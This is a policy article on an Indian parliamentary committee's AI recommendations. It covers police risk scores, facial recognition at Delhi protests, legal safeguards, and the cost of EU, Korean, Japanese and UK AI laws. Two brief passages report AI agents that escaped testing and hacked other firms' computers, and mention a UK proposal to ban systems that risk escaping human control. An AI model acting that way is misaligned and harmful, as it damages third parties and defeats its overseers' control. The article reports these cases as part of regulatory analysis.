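| A police database "assigns risk scores" based on predicted future behaviour | The scores are "envisaged" for software still under development, and the entry does not define what they predict |
| The headline refers to "citizens' crime risk" | The entry concerns suspects, repeat offenders and lists of offenders, not the whole population |
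| The database will link a suspect's cases, with a quoted definition of the method | The feature is in the database table, but the quoted definition comes from an answer about intelligence work |
| DRDO is researching lethal autonomous weapons | The ministry attributes the research to state-owned defence firms, unnamed organisations, universities and start-ups |

These corrections mean the projects are less advanced than the article suggests, but they don't remove the concern. It is best to set limits on a risk score before 17,762 police stations start using it. ThePrint is also right that the ministry named no body to oversee autonomous weapons.

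### Safeguards, and a committee that asked for updates

The Defence Ministry had thought harder about safeguards than the Home Ministry. Its concerns included opaque decisions, reduced human judgement and deliberate attacks on AI models. It had published a framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI in October 2024. It planned to keep human oversight in "critical operations" and to log and monitor systems after deployment, and it wanted national test ranges for autonomous systems. But it did not define a critical operation, and its evidence included no way for an outsider to check whether a unit had followed the framework.

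The Home Ministry wanted binding rules for AI in internal security, but its answers about particular systems were much weaker. When asked about collecting data from the internet, the ministry said that agencies use only public information, so "privacy is never violated". In the same reply, it listed names, phone numbers and dating profiles among the data that software might collect. These are personal information even when they are public, and a file that combines them reveals far more than any single post.

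The committee also asked whether the ministry had access to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, for facial recognition in the states. The ministry replied that its cybercrime centre had no such access. This reply did not cover the state police forces, which were the subject of the question, and the committee did not point this out.

The committee does not mention risk scores in its recommendations on the Home Ministry (Part II, paragraphs 17 to 24). It praises the ministry's "formidable AI enabled steps" and hopes for more of them. It wants states' data on arrested cybercriminals integrated soon, and it urges the use of AI against illegal immigration. In paragraph 25, on defence, it repeats the warning about unintended outcomes but leaves out the Defence Ministry's preference for semi-automatic control. It asks that ministry to report back on a "way-out" of the challenges.

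The income tax department, which can do less harm to people than the police can, was more careful. It told the committee that predictive tools need checks against false positives so that honest taxpayers do not suffer. The committee could have asked the Home Ministry for the same assurance.

### Three legal limits, all with gaps

The Home Ministry also credited the DPDP Act with helping to prevent AI-based surveillance by the state. The Act's exemptions mostly defeat the claim.

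Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state agency from the whole Act on grounds such as national security and public order. The government doesn't have to show that the exemption is necessary or proportionate. A 2018 draft of the law, by a committee under the retired Supreme Court judge B. N. Srikrishna, would have required both. Even an agency without that exemption is exempt from most of the Act's duties when it handles data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. It must still keep the data secure, but the person the data describes loses the rights to see and correct it. The man in Bhopal therefore could not use the Act to find the Indore burglary in his profile, even once it is fully in force.

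The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 lets the police take photographs, fingerprints and iris scans from convicts and people they arrest. A magistrate can order anyone to provide them if that would help an investigation. The National Crime Records Bureau may keep the records for 75 years, but it must destroy the records of anyone with no previous conviction who is released without trial, discharged or finally acquitted, unless a court orders otherwise. The Home Ministry told the committee that a new system would use these photographs for facial recognition.

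The Act lets the bureau compare its records with other crime records and share them with the police. It does not mention scanning crowds, set an accuracy standard or require anyone to tell people when they are matched. Kava and Karunakaran, in *Explained*, noted that India has no dedicated law on facial recognition.

The remaining limit is constitutional. In August 2017, in a case brought by the retired judge K. S. Puttaswamy, nine Supreme Court judges unanimously held that privacy is a fundamental right. The lead opinion set out a test for any state intrusion:

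- Legality: a law must authorise it.
- Necessity: it must serve a legitimate aim of the state.
- Proportionality: the method must suit that aim and go no further than the aim requires.

This test already binds the police and the armed forces, and supporters of the present system can fairly say that a citizen has stronger rights against the state than against a private lender. But people can challenge an intrusion only if they know about it, and someone with a secret risk score sees only that the police keep stopping them.

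### The faces at Jantar Mantar

The Supreme Court now has a case to which it can apply the test. In July 2026 a group called the Cockroach Janta Party led protests at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, and the police used facial recognition on the crowd. In August the court asked the central government and the police commissioner to respond to a petition about this use, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026). The petition also asks the court to make private vendors delete the biometric data they collected.

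Delhi Police told the court on 18 August that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July. According to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, the force argued that this was a proportionate way to prevent crime and protect life and property. The police said the system covered only serious offences and did not create or keep profiles of everyone present.

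That defence has some weight, because a system that discards unmatched faces at once is much less intrusive than one that stores them. But the software still has to analyse every face on camera to find matches. The police also said the database covers people *accused* of serious offences, so a "criminal record" here may not involve a conviction. Only 92 of the 2,873, or about 3 per cent, were linked to more than ten cases each. An accused person on bail can usually attend a peaceful protest, but may stay at home if the police will record their attendance.

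Some of the matches were wrong. Sankpal reports in *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw* that an Indian Express investigation found 25 of the people identified had been in jail at the time. The paper gives the total as 2,837, probably with two digits swapped. The 25 are just under 1 per cent of the matches, but the true error rate is likely to be higher, because most people whom the software wrongly placed at the protest were not in jail, so checking jail records would not reveal those errors.

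A rough calculation shows how much higher the error rate could be. If the software's mistakes fell evenly across everyone in the database, and 5 per cent of those people were in jail that week, the 25 matches to people in jail would imply about 500 mistakes, or 17 per cent of the total. If 20 per cent were in jail, the figure would be 125 mistakes, or 4 per cent. Both jail shares are invented, and some of the 25 matches could reflect faulty prison records. Delhi Police could replace this guesswork by publishing how many matches an officer checked in person and how many of those were correct.

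The 25 errors were also easy to prevent. CCTNS is meant to let the police and prisons share data, so a check against prison records should have removed anyone in custody from the list.

The Delhi police's earlier record with facial recognition is mixed. In April 2018 they reported using it to trace nearly 3,000 missing children in four days, a benefit any fair law should preserve. That August they told the Delhi High Court that the system was accurate only about 2 per cent of the time. In 2019 the ministry for women and children put the figure below 1 per cent and said the system sometimes confused boys with girls. The software has improved a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to the 2026 cameras. The threshold the police reported to the Internet Freedom Foundation in 2022 is more relevant. They said they treated any similarity score above 80 per cent as a positive match.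 The chance that a match is right also depends on the size of the database and the quality of the image, so a score of 80 per cent does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a correct match.

### Speed, secrecy and a duty to keep rules

Security agencies have good reasons to resist a general AI law. If the police learn that a bomber is in a crowded railway station, they can't wait a day for a regulator to approve a search, and officers can't compare thousands of faces by eye. Publishing a watch list would warn the people on it, and publishing how a torpedo recognises a warship would help an enemy disguise its ships. The Defence Ministry says that autonomous weapons can reduce casualties by keeping soldiers out of dangerous missions, and an army that must wait for human approval may lose to one that does not.

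These arguments support secrecy about particular operations, but they are much weaker as reasons to have no rules. The law can state publicly who may go on a watch list, how long the police may keep a match and who must check it before an arrest, while the list stays secret. Some police officials accept the need for limits. At a conference in July 2026, an official of the police research bureau called AI a "force multiplier", while a colleague asked for strong safeguards against its misuse, according to Prokerala's *AI is transforming policing from reactive to preventive* (2026).

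Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1996, India has required a senior official, normally the home secretary, to authorise phone tapping and a review committee to examine the orders afterwards. In an emergency, officers can act first and seek approval later. The same procedure would suit the use of live facial recognition to search for someone in a crowd.

An AI law that binds the police would need better oversight than phone tapping gets. Justice Srikrishna's committee reported in 2018 that a review committee had 15,000 to 18,000 interception orders to review at each meeting, far too many to read. An independent auditor could instead examine a random sample of facial recognition matches every month and publish the error rate without naming anyone.

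The case for binding the police is strong because their mistakes can do serious harm. A shopkeeper refused a loan because of a bad model can try another lender, but the man in Bhopal cannot choose another police force. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes the use of AI and surveillance against student protests as a way to stamp out dissent. Even if that description goes too far, a law that punishes a teenager for a fake video but places no duty on an officer who acts on a false match would be worrying.

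Parliament could not simply regulate all policing, because the Constitution gives police and public order to the states. It can legislate on criminal procedure, as it did in 2022, and set conditions for the central database and the national forces. An AI law could therefore require officers to have other evidence before arresting anyone on a facial match, and bar them from using a risk score as grounds for a search. It could also give people a way to correct a wrongly merged record, through an independent official if the police can't safely show them the file.

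Weapons probably belong in a separate law. A regulator that audits lenders and chatbots would know little about torpedoes, and the rules would need exceptions for missile defence, where there is no time to seek approval. Parliament could still make the ministry's own promises binding by requiring an officer's approval for other attacks, independent testing, and confidential reports to its defence committee. The government has been wary of outside limits on these weapons. In December 2023 India was one of four countries to vote against a United Nations resolution that expressed concern about them and asked the Secretary-General to report on them.

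## Whether a comprehensive law would slow AI development

A comprehensive AI law can cost developers almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the duties Parliament puts in it. The committee cited binding laws abroad as a reason for India to explore one. Opponents fear a law would slow innovation, and the AI Governance Guidelines reflect that concern in their principle of "Innovation over Restraint". Experience abroad offers little evidence for either side so far, because Japan's Act has no penalties, South Korea is not yet imposing fines, and the EU has postponed its most expensive duties until December 2027 or later.

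### Strict and light statutes

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by use, according to the text the Council of the European Union published in 2024. It bans a few practices and treats other uses as high-risk, including marking exams, screening job applicants and helping to run a power grid. A company selling a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make sure a person can oversee it, and show that it conforms to the Act before putting it on the market. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document how they trained and tested them. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes the model has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must also look for serious dangers and reduce them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches.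 For large companies, the higher figure applies.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is much lighter. It covers only high-impact uses, the most powerful models and generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). A lender that screens applicants with AI must tell them so in advance, and companies must label AI output that people could mistake for reality. Failing to label it can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* notes that officials will usually order a company to fix the problem before fining it.

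Japan's law, the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), is lighter still and mostly gives instructions to the government. The prime minister chairs a headquarters of all the ministers, which drafts a national AI plan. Officials must write guidelines, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and advise companies on what they learn. Businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* still counts it as comprehensive legislation, which is reasonable because it covers every sector.

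The committee cited other countries' stringent and binding laws but did not name the countries. The EU's law is both stringent and binding, South Korea's is binding but hardly stringent, and Japan's is barely stringent or binding. None of the three is mainly about misuse. Better examples of laws against misuse would have been Italy's 2025 AI law, which made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes, and the American Take It Down Act of the same year, which punishes people who publish intimate deepfakes without consent. Offences like these burden honest developers very little, so if the committee only wanted a law against fraudsters and bullies, the objection that it would slow innovation hardly applies.

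The statutes also differ on security. The EU's Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. It covers the police, and lists facial recognition in public places as high-risk where the law allows it. Police forces must register such systems in a non-public part of the EU database. South Korea also exempts AI used only for defence or national security, but treats biometric analysis in criminal investigations as high-impact. The Japanese Act mentions national security only as a reason to develop AI. An Indian law modelled on any of these would not restrain a torpedo that selects its own target, but the European register shows that a government can regulate police software without publishing how it works.

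### Which duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the timetable for the high-risk duties and added a ban on AI tools that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

| EU duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
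| Machine-readable marks from generators already on sale by August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual image tools | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and exams | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

The delay does not suspend duties that had already taken effect, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. EU legislators postponed the rest because the technical standards were late and some countries had not set up enforcement authorities. Without the delay, a company would have had to prove that its hiring software met requirements that had no agreed test. India would face the same problem. MeitY told the committee that no accepted conformity standards for AI existed.

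The EU's new ban covers the toolmakers that Indian law mostly misses. A company may not sell an app intended to digitally undress people without their consent. It also may not sell a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result. The EU added this rule less than eight months after the European Commission proposed amending the Act. MeitY's deepfake rules took less time, but the EU's pace still weakens the argument that a comprehensive statute cannot keep up with technology.

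Enforcement has barely started. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that in October the European Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. By 6 December the office was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines could reach 3 per cent of yearly sales.

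Constantin noted that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, which it defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into someone else's computers is acting outside the laboratory but not for its intended purpose, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers it. If India wants to hear about such incidents, it should write a reporting duty that begins before a model goes on the market.

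South Korea has hardly tested its law either, because a start-up that ignored it in 2026 ran little risk of a fine. The science ministry is holding off on most investigations and fines for at least a year, except where AI causes serious harm such as a death, according to the International Trade Administration, the US agency that advises exporters. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* describes a grace period of several years and quotes ministry documents that call for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

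Japan's Act contains no fines that could be suspended. The government has at least produced the first national plan the Act provided for, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025.

### Evidence on the cost of regulation

The best official evidence for the opponents comes from the EU. The preamble to the July regulation says that delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities had caused a compliance burden "heavier than expected". It adds that keeping the original date would have risked a significant rise in costs. Legislators also softened a duty to train staff in AI because data indicated that it burdened smaller firms in particular.

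These statements deserve some weight, since governments seldom volunteer that their own laws cost too much. But the preamble gives no amounts in euros, and it was written to justify a delay, which was a reason to stress the burden. It also attributes most of that burden to poor timing. Parliament could avoid that part of the cost by starting each duty only once the relevant standard exists.

Most of the figures in circulation are forecasts from 2021, three years before the Act became law. The Commission estimated that a high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it, which together come to 5 to 9 per cent of the price. The study behind those estimates also put the cost of building a quality management system from nothing at €193,000 to €330,000. A company with 100 high-risk products could spread the higher sum at €3,300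 per product, but a start-up with one product would bear all of it. The EU has since extended a simplified version of this requirement from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, predicted in the same year that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the Commission's study, replied that the prediction misused their numbers by applying a worst-case rate, meant for firms with no quality controls, to firms in general. Their criticism is persuasive, but their own estimates were also guesses about a draft that legislators later changed substantially.

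Economists have measured the effects of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found that young European technology firms raised less money afterwards than American ones did. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of apps left Google's app store and new arrivals fell by half.

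These results are the strongest reason to take the innovation objection seriously, because they measure what firms did rather than what they feared. But they are only a rough guide to the effects of an AI law. The GDPR applies to almost every business that holds personal data, while the EU's high-risk list covers a limited set of uses. Many of the apps that disappeared may also have had few users or collected data they did not need. India already has its own data protection law, whose main duties begin in May 2027, so firms will face some of this burden whether or not Parliament passes an AI law.

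Digital regulation can evidently delay AI products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after some 180 other countries, because the Irish privacy regulator had asked questions. In 2024 Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones for months and blamed a competition law. Both products eventually arrived, and neither delay was due to the AI Act.

The evidence from South Korea is mostly complaints. Ynetnews reported that start-ups warned of compliance burdens when the law took effect. A month earlier, the Startup Alliance, an industry group, had found that 98 per cent of Korean AI start-ups were unprepared. That survey is weak evidence of how large the burden is, because a firm can be unprepared for a law even if complying would take only two days. Comparing Korean and Japanese AI investment in 2026 would reveal little about the effect of fines, because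 Korea's are suspended and Japan's law has none.

### The $967 billion forecast

The 27th Report also includes a forecast that AI will add $967 billion to India's economy by 2035. A reader could easily take this figure as the amount a bad law would put at risk.

The number probably comes from *Rewire for Growth* (2017), a report by the consultancy Accenture, which gave $957 billion. Someone may have miscopied a digit. Accenture compared two versions of the Indian economy in 2035, one that followed existing trends and one in which businesses had widely adopted AI. In the second, the economy grew about 1.3 percentage points faster each year. The model treated AI as a new factor of production, alongside labour and capital.

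The forecast therefore describes what AI could add if Indian firms adopt it widely. It predates ChatGPT by five years, and Accenture sells advice on adopting AI. The forecast does not compare India with an AI law to India without one, so nobody can use it to estimate what regulation would cost.

If a strict law discouraged some firms and cut the gain from AI by 2 per cent, India would lose about $19 billion. It would gain the same amount if a clear rule on liability persuaded cautious hospitals and banks to buy AI sooner and raised the gain by 2 per cent. Both percentages are invented, and there is no good evidence for choosing one over the other. The Japanese government at least thought the second effect possible. Its Cabinet Office justified Japan's law by saying that the country lagged in AI and that many citizens were concerned about it.

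### Foreign models and small Indian developers

Most of the leading models that Indians use come from American companies, and OpenAI has called India its second-largest market. An Indian law would not slow these companies' research in the United States, but it could lead them to release a new model in India later or without some features, which would hurt Indian start-ups that build on the model.

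The risk that a comprehensive law would slow AI development depends on how much it differs from other countries' rules. A developer that already documents its models for the EU could send much the same file to Delhi at little extra cost. A requirement unique to India, such as an audit before every release, would give developers a stronger reason to launch elsewhere first. India's hundreds of millions of potential users give it bargaining power, but many of them pay little or nothing, which reduces that power.

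Indian model developers are small compared with foreign ones and rely heavily on the state. The Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, for example, received subsidised use of 4,096 advanced processors from the IndiaAI Mission to build an Indian model. The government could regulate these firms lightly without an Act by requiring safety tests and published results as a condition of the subsidy. Foreign developers take no subsidy, so an Act would add more to the government's power over them than over Sarvam.

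A threshold based on the computing used in training would spare nearly all Indian developers from the heaviest duties. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is 60 per cent of the EU's threshold and 6 per cent of South Korea's. When South Korea's law took effect, officials there said no existing model met all their criteria. India could copy either threshold but would have to revise it as developers learn to build capable models with less computing.

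Such a threshold suits dangers that come from a model's raw ability, like finding flaws in a bank's software, but it does not cover a small model that clones voices or misjudges loan applicants.

The harder case is a start-up of eight people in Pune that adapts an American model to score borrowers and sells the result to 50 lenders. It does almost no training of its own, but lenders using its software might reject 100,000 people a year. Under the EU's approach, a firm that turns a general system into a high-risk one takes on the legal duties of a high-risk provider, which would be a real burden for eight people. Yet exempting the firm because it is small would leave every rejected borrower without protection, and lenders could avoid the law by buying from small suppliers.

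Cutting paperwork would answer the start-up objection better than removing responsibility. The EU gives small firms simplified documentation and priority in its supervised trials, and caps their fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, rather than the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for breaching a high-risk duty, compared with €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. In July the EU extended some of this relief to firms that have outgrown the small category, so that a growing company does not take on every duty at once. An Indian law could do the same, and also require the Pune firm to test its scores for bias once a year with a free government tool.

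South Korea has a useful rule that requires large overseas AI companies to appoint a representative in the country. One of the size thresholds is worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million), according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that companies can be fined for failing to appoint a representative. India's IT Rules already make large social networks appoint officers who live in India. Extending that requirement to large model developers would cost Indian start-ups nothing.

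### A more detailed request in London

The Indian committee's request is too short for anyone to estimate what it would cost. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members also come from both houses of Parliament, made a similar but much more detailed request to its government in September 2026.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) followed an inquiry that began in July 2025. The committee held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. Its witnesses included campaigners, academics, regulators, large technology firms and the minister for AI, a much wider range than the Indian committee heard. The report has 233 paragraphs and 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

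| | Indian committee | UK committee |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Explore a comprehensive law | Bring in a dedicated AI Bill |
| Harms named | Fraud, intimidation and deepfakes | Discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of redress, as well as sexual deepfakes |
| Finding on existing law | None | "Patchy and confused" |
| Regulator | None proposed | An independent body that can take systems off the market |
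| Bans | None; age limits to be explored | Subliminal techniques, emotional inference and some uses of biometric data |
| Duties on developers | None named | Due diligence for high-risk systems, according to each company's role |

The UK committee did not draft clauses, and it left the exact list of bans to a public consultation. But its proposals are clear enough for a minister to know what it wants and for a company to begin estimating the cost. Some of the proposals would be expensive. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, whereas the EU lets most providers check their own. Rijo also reports that the committee would prohibit very powerful systems that risk causing widespread harm, including by escaping human control. That ban would directly and deliberately slow some AI development in Britain.

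The committee says in its summary that none of this need compromise the use of AI for growth where that can be done safely. It quotes a witness in support, who said that "the only growth worth having is one that protects human rights". The witness's remark is about which growth is worthwhile and does not estimate the law's economic cost.

Detailed recommendations do not guarantee action either. Rijo notes that British ministers promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024 and had not produced a Bill more than two years later. The UK committee's recommendations don't bind ministers, whose reply was due in mid-November. But to reject the report, ministers have to explain why a new regulator, prior approval or a particular ban is a bad idea.
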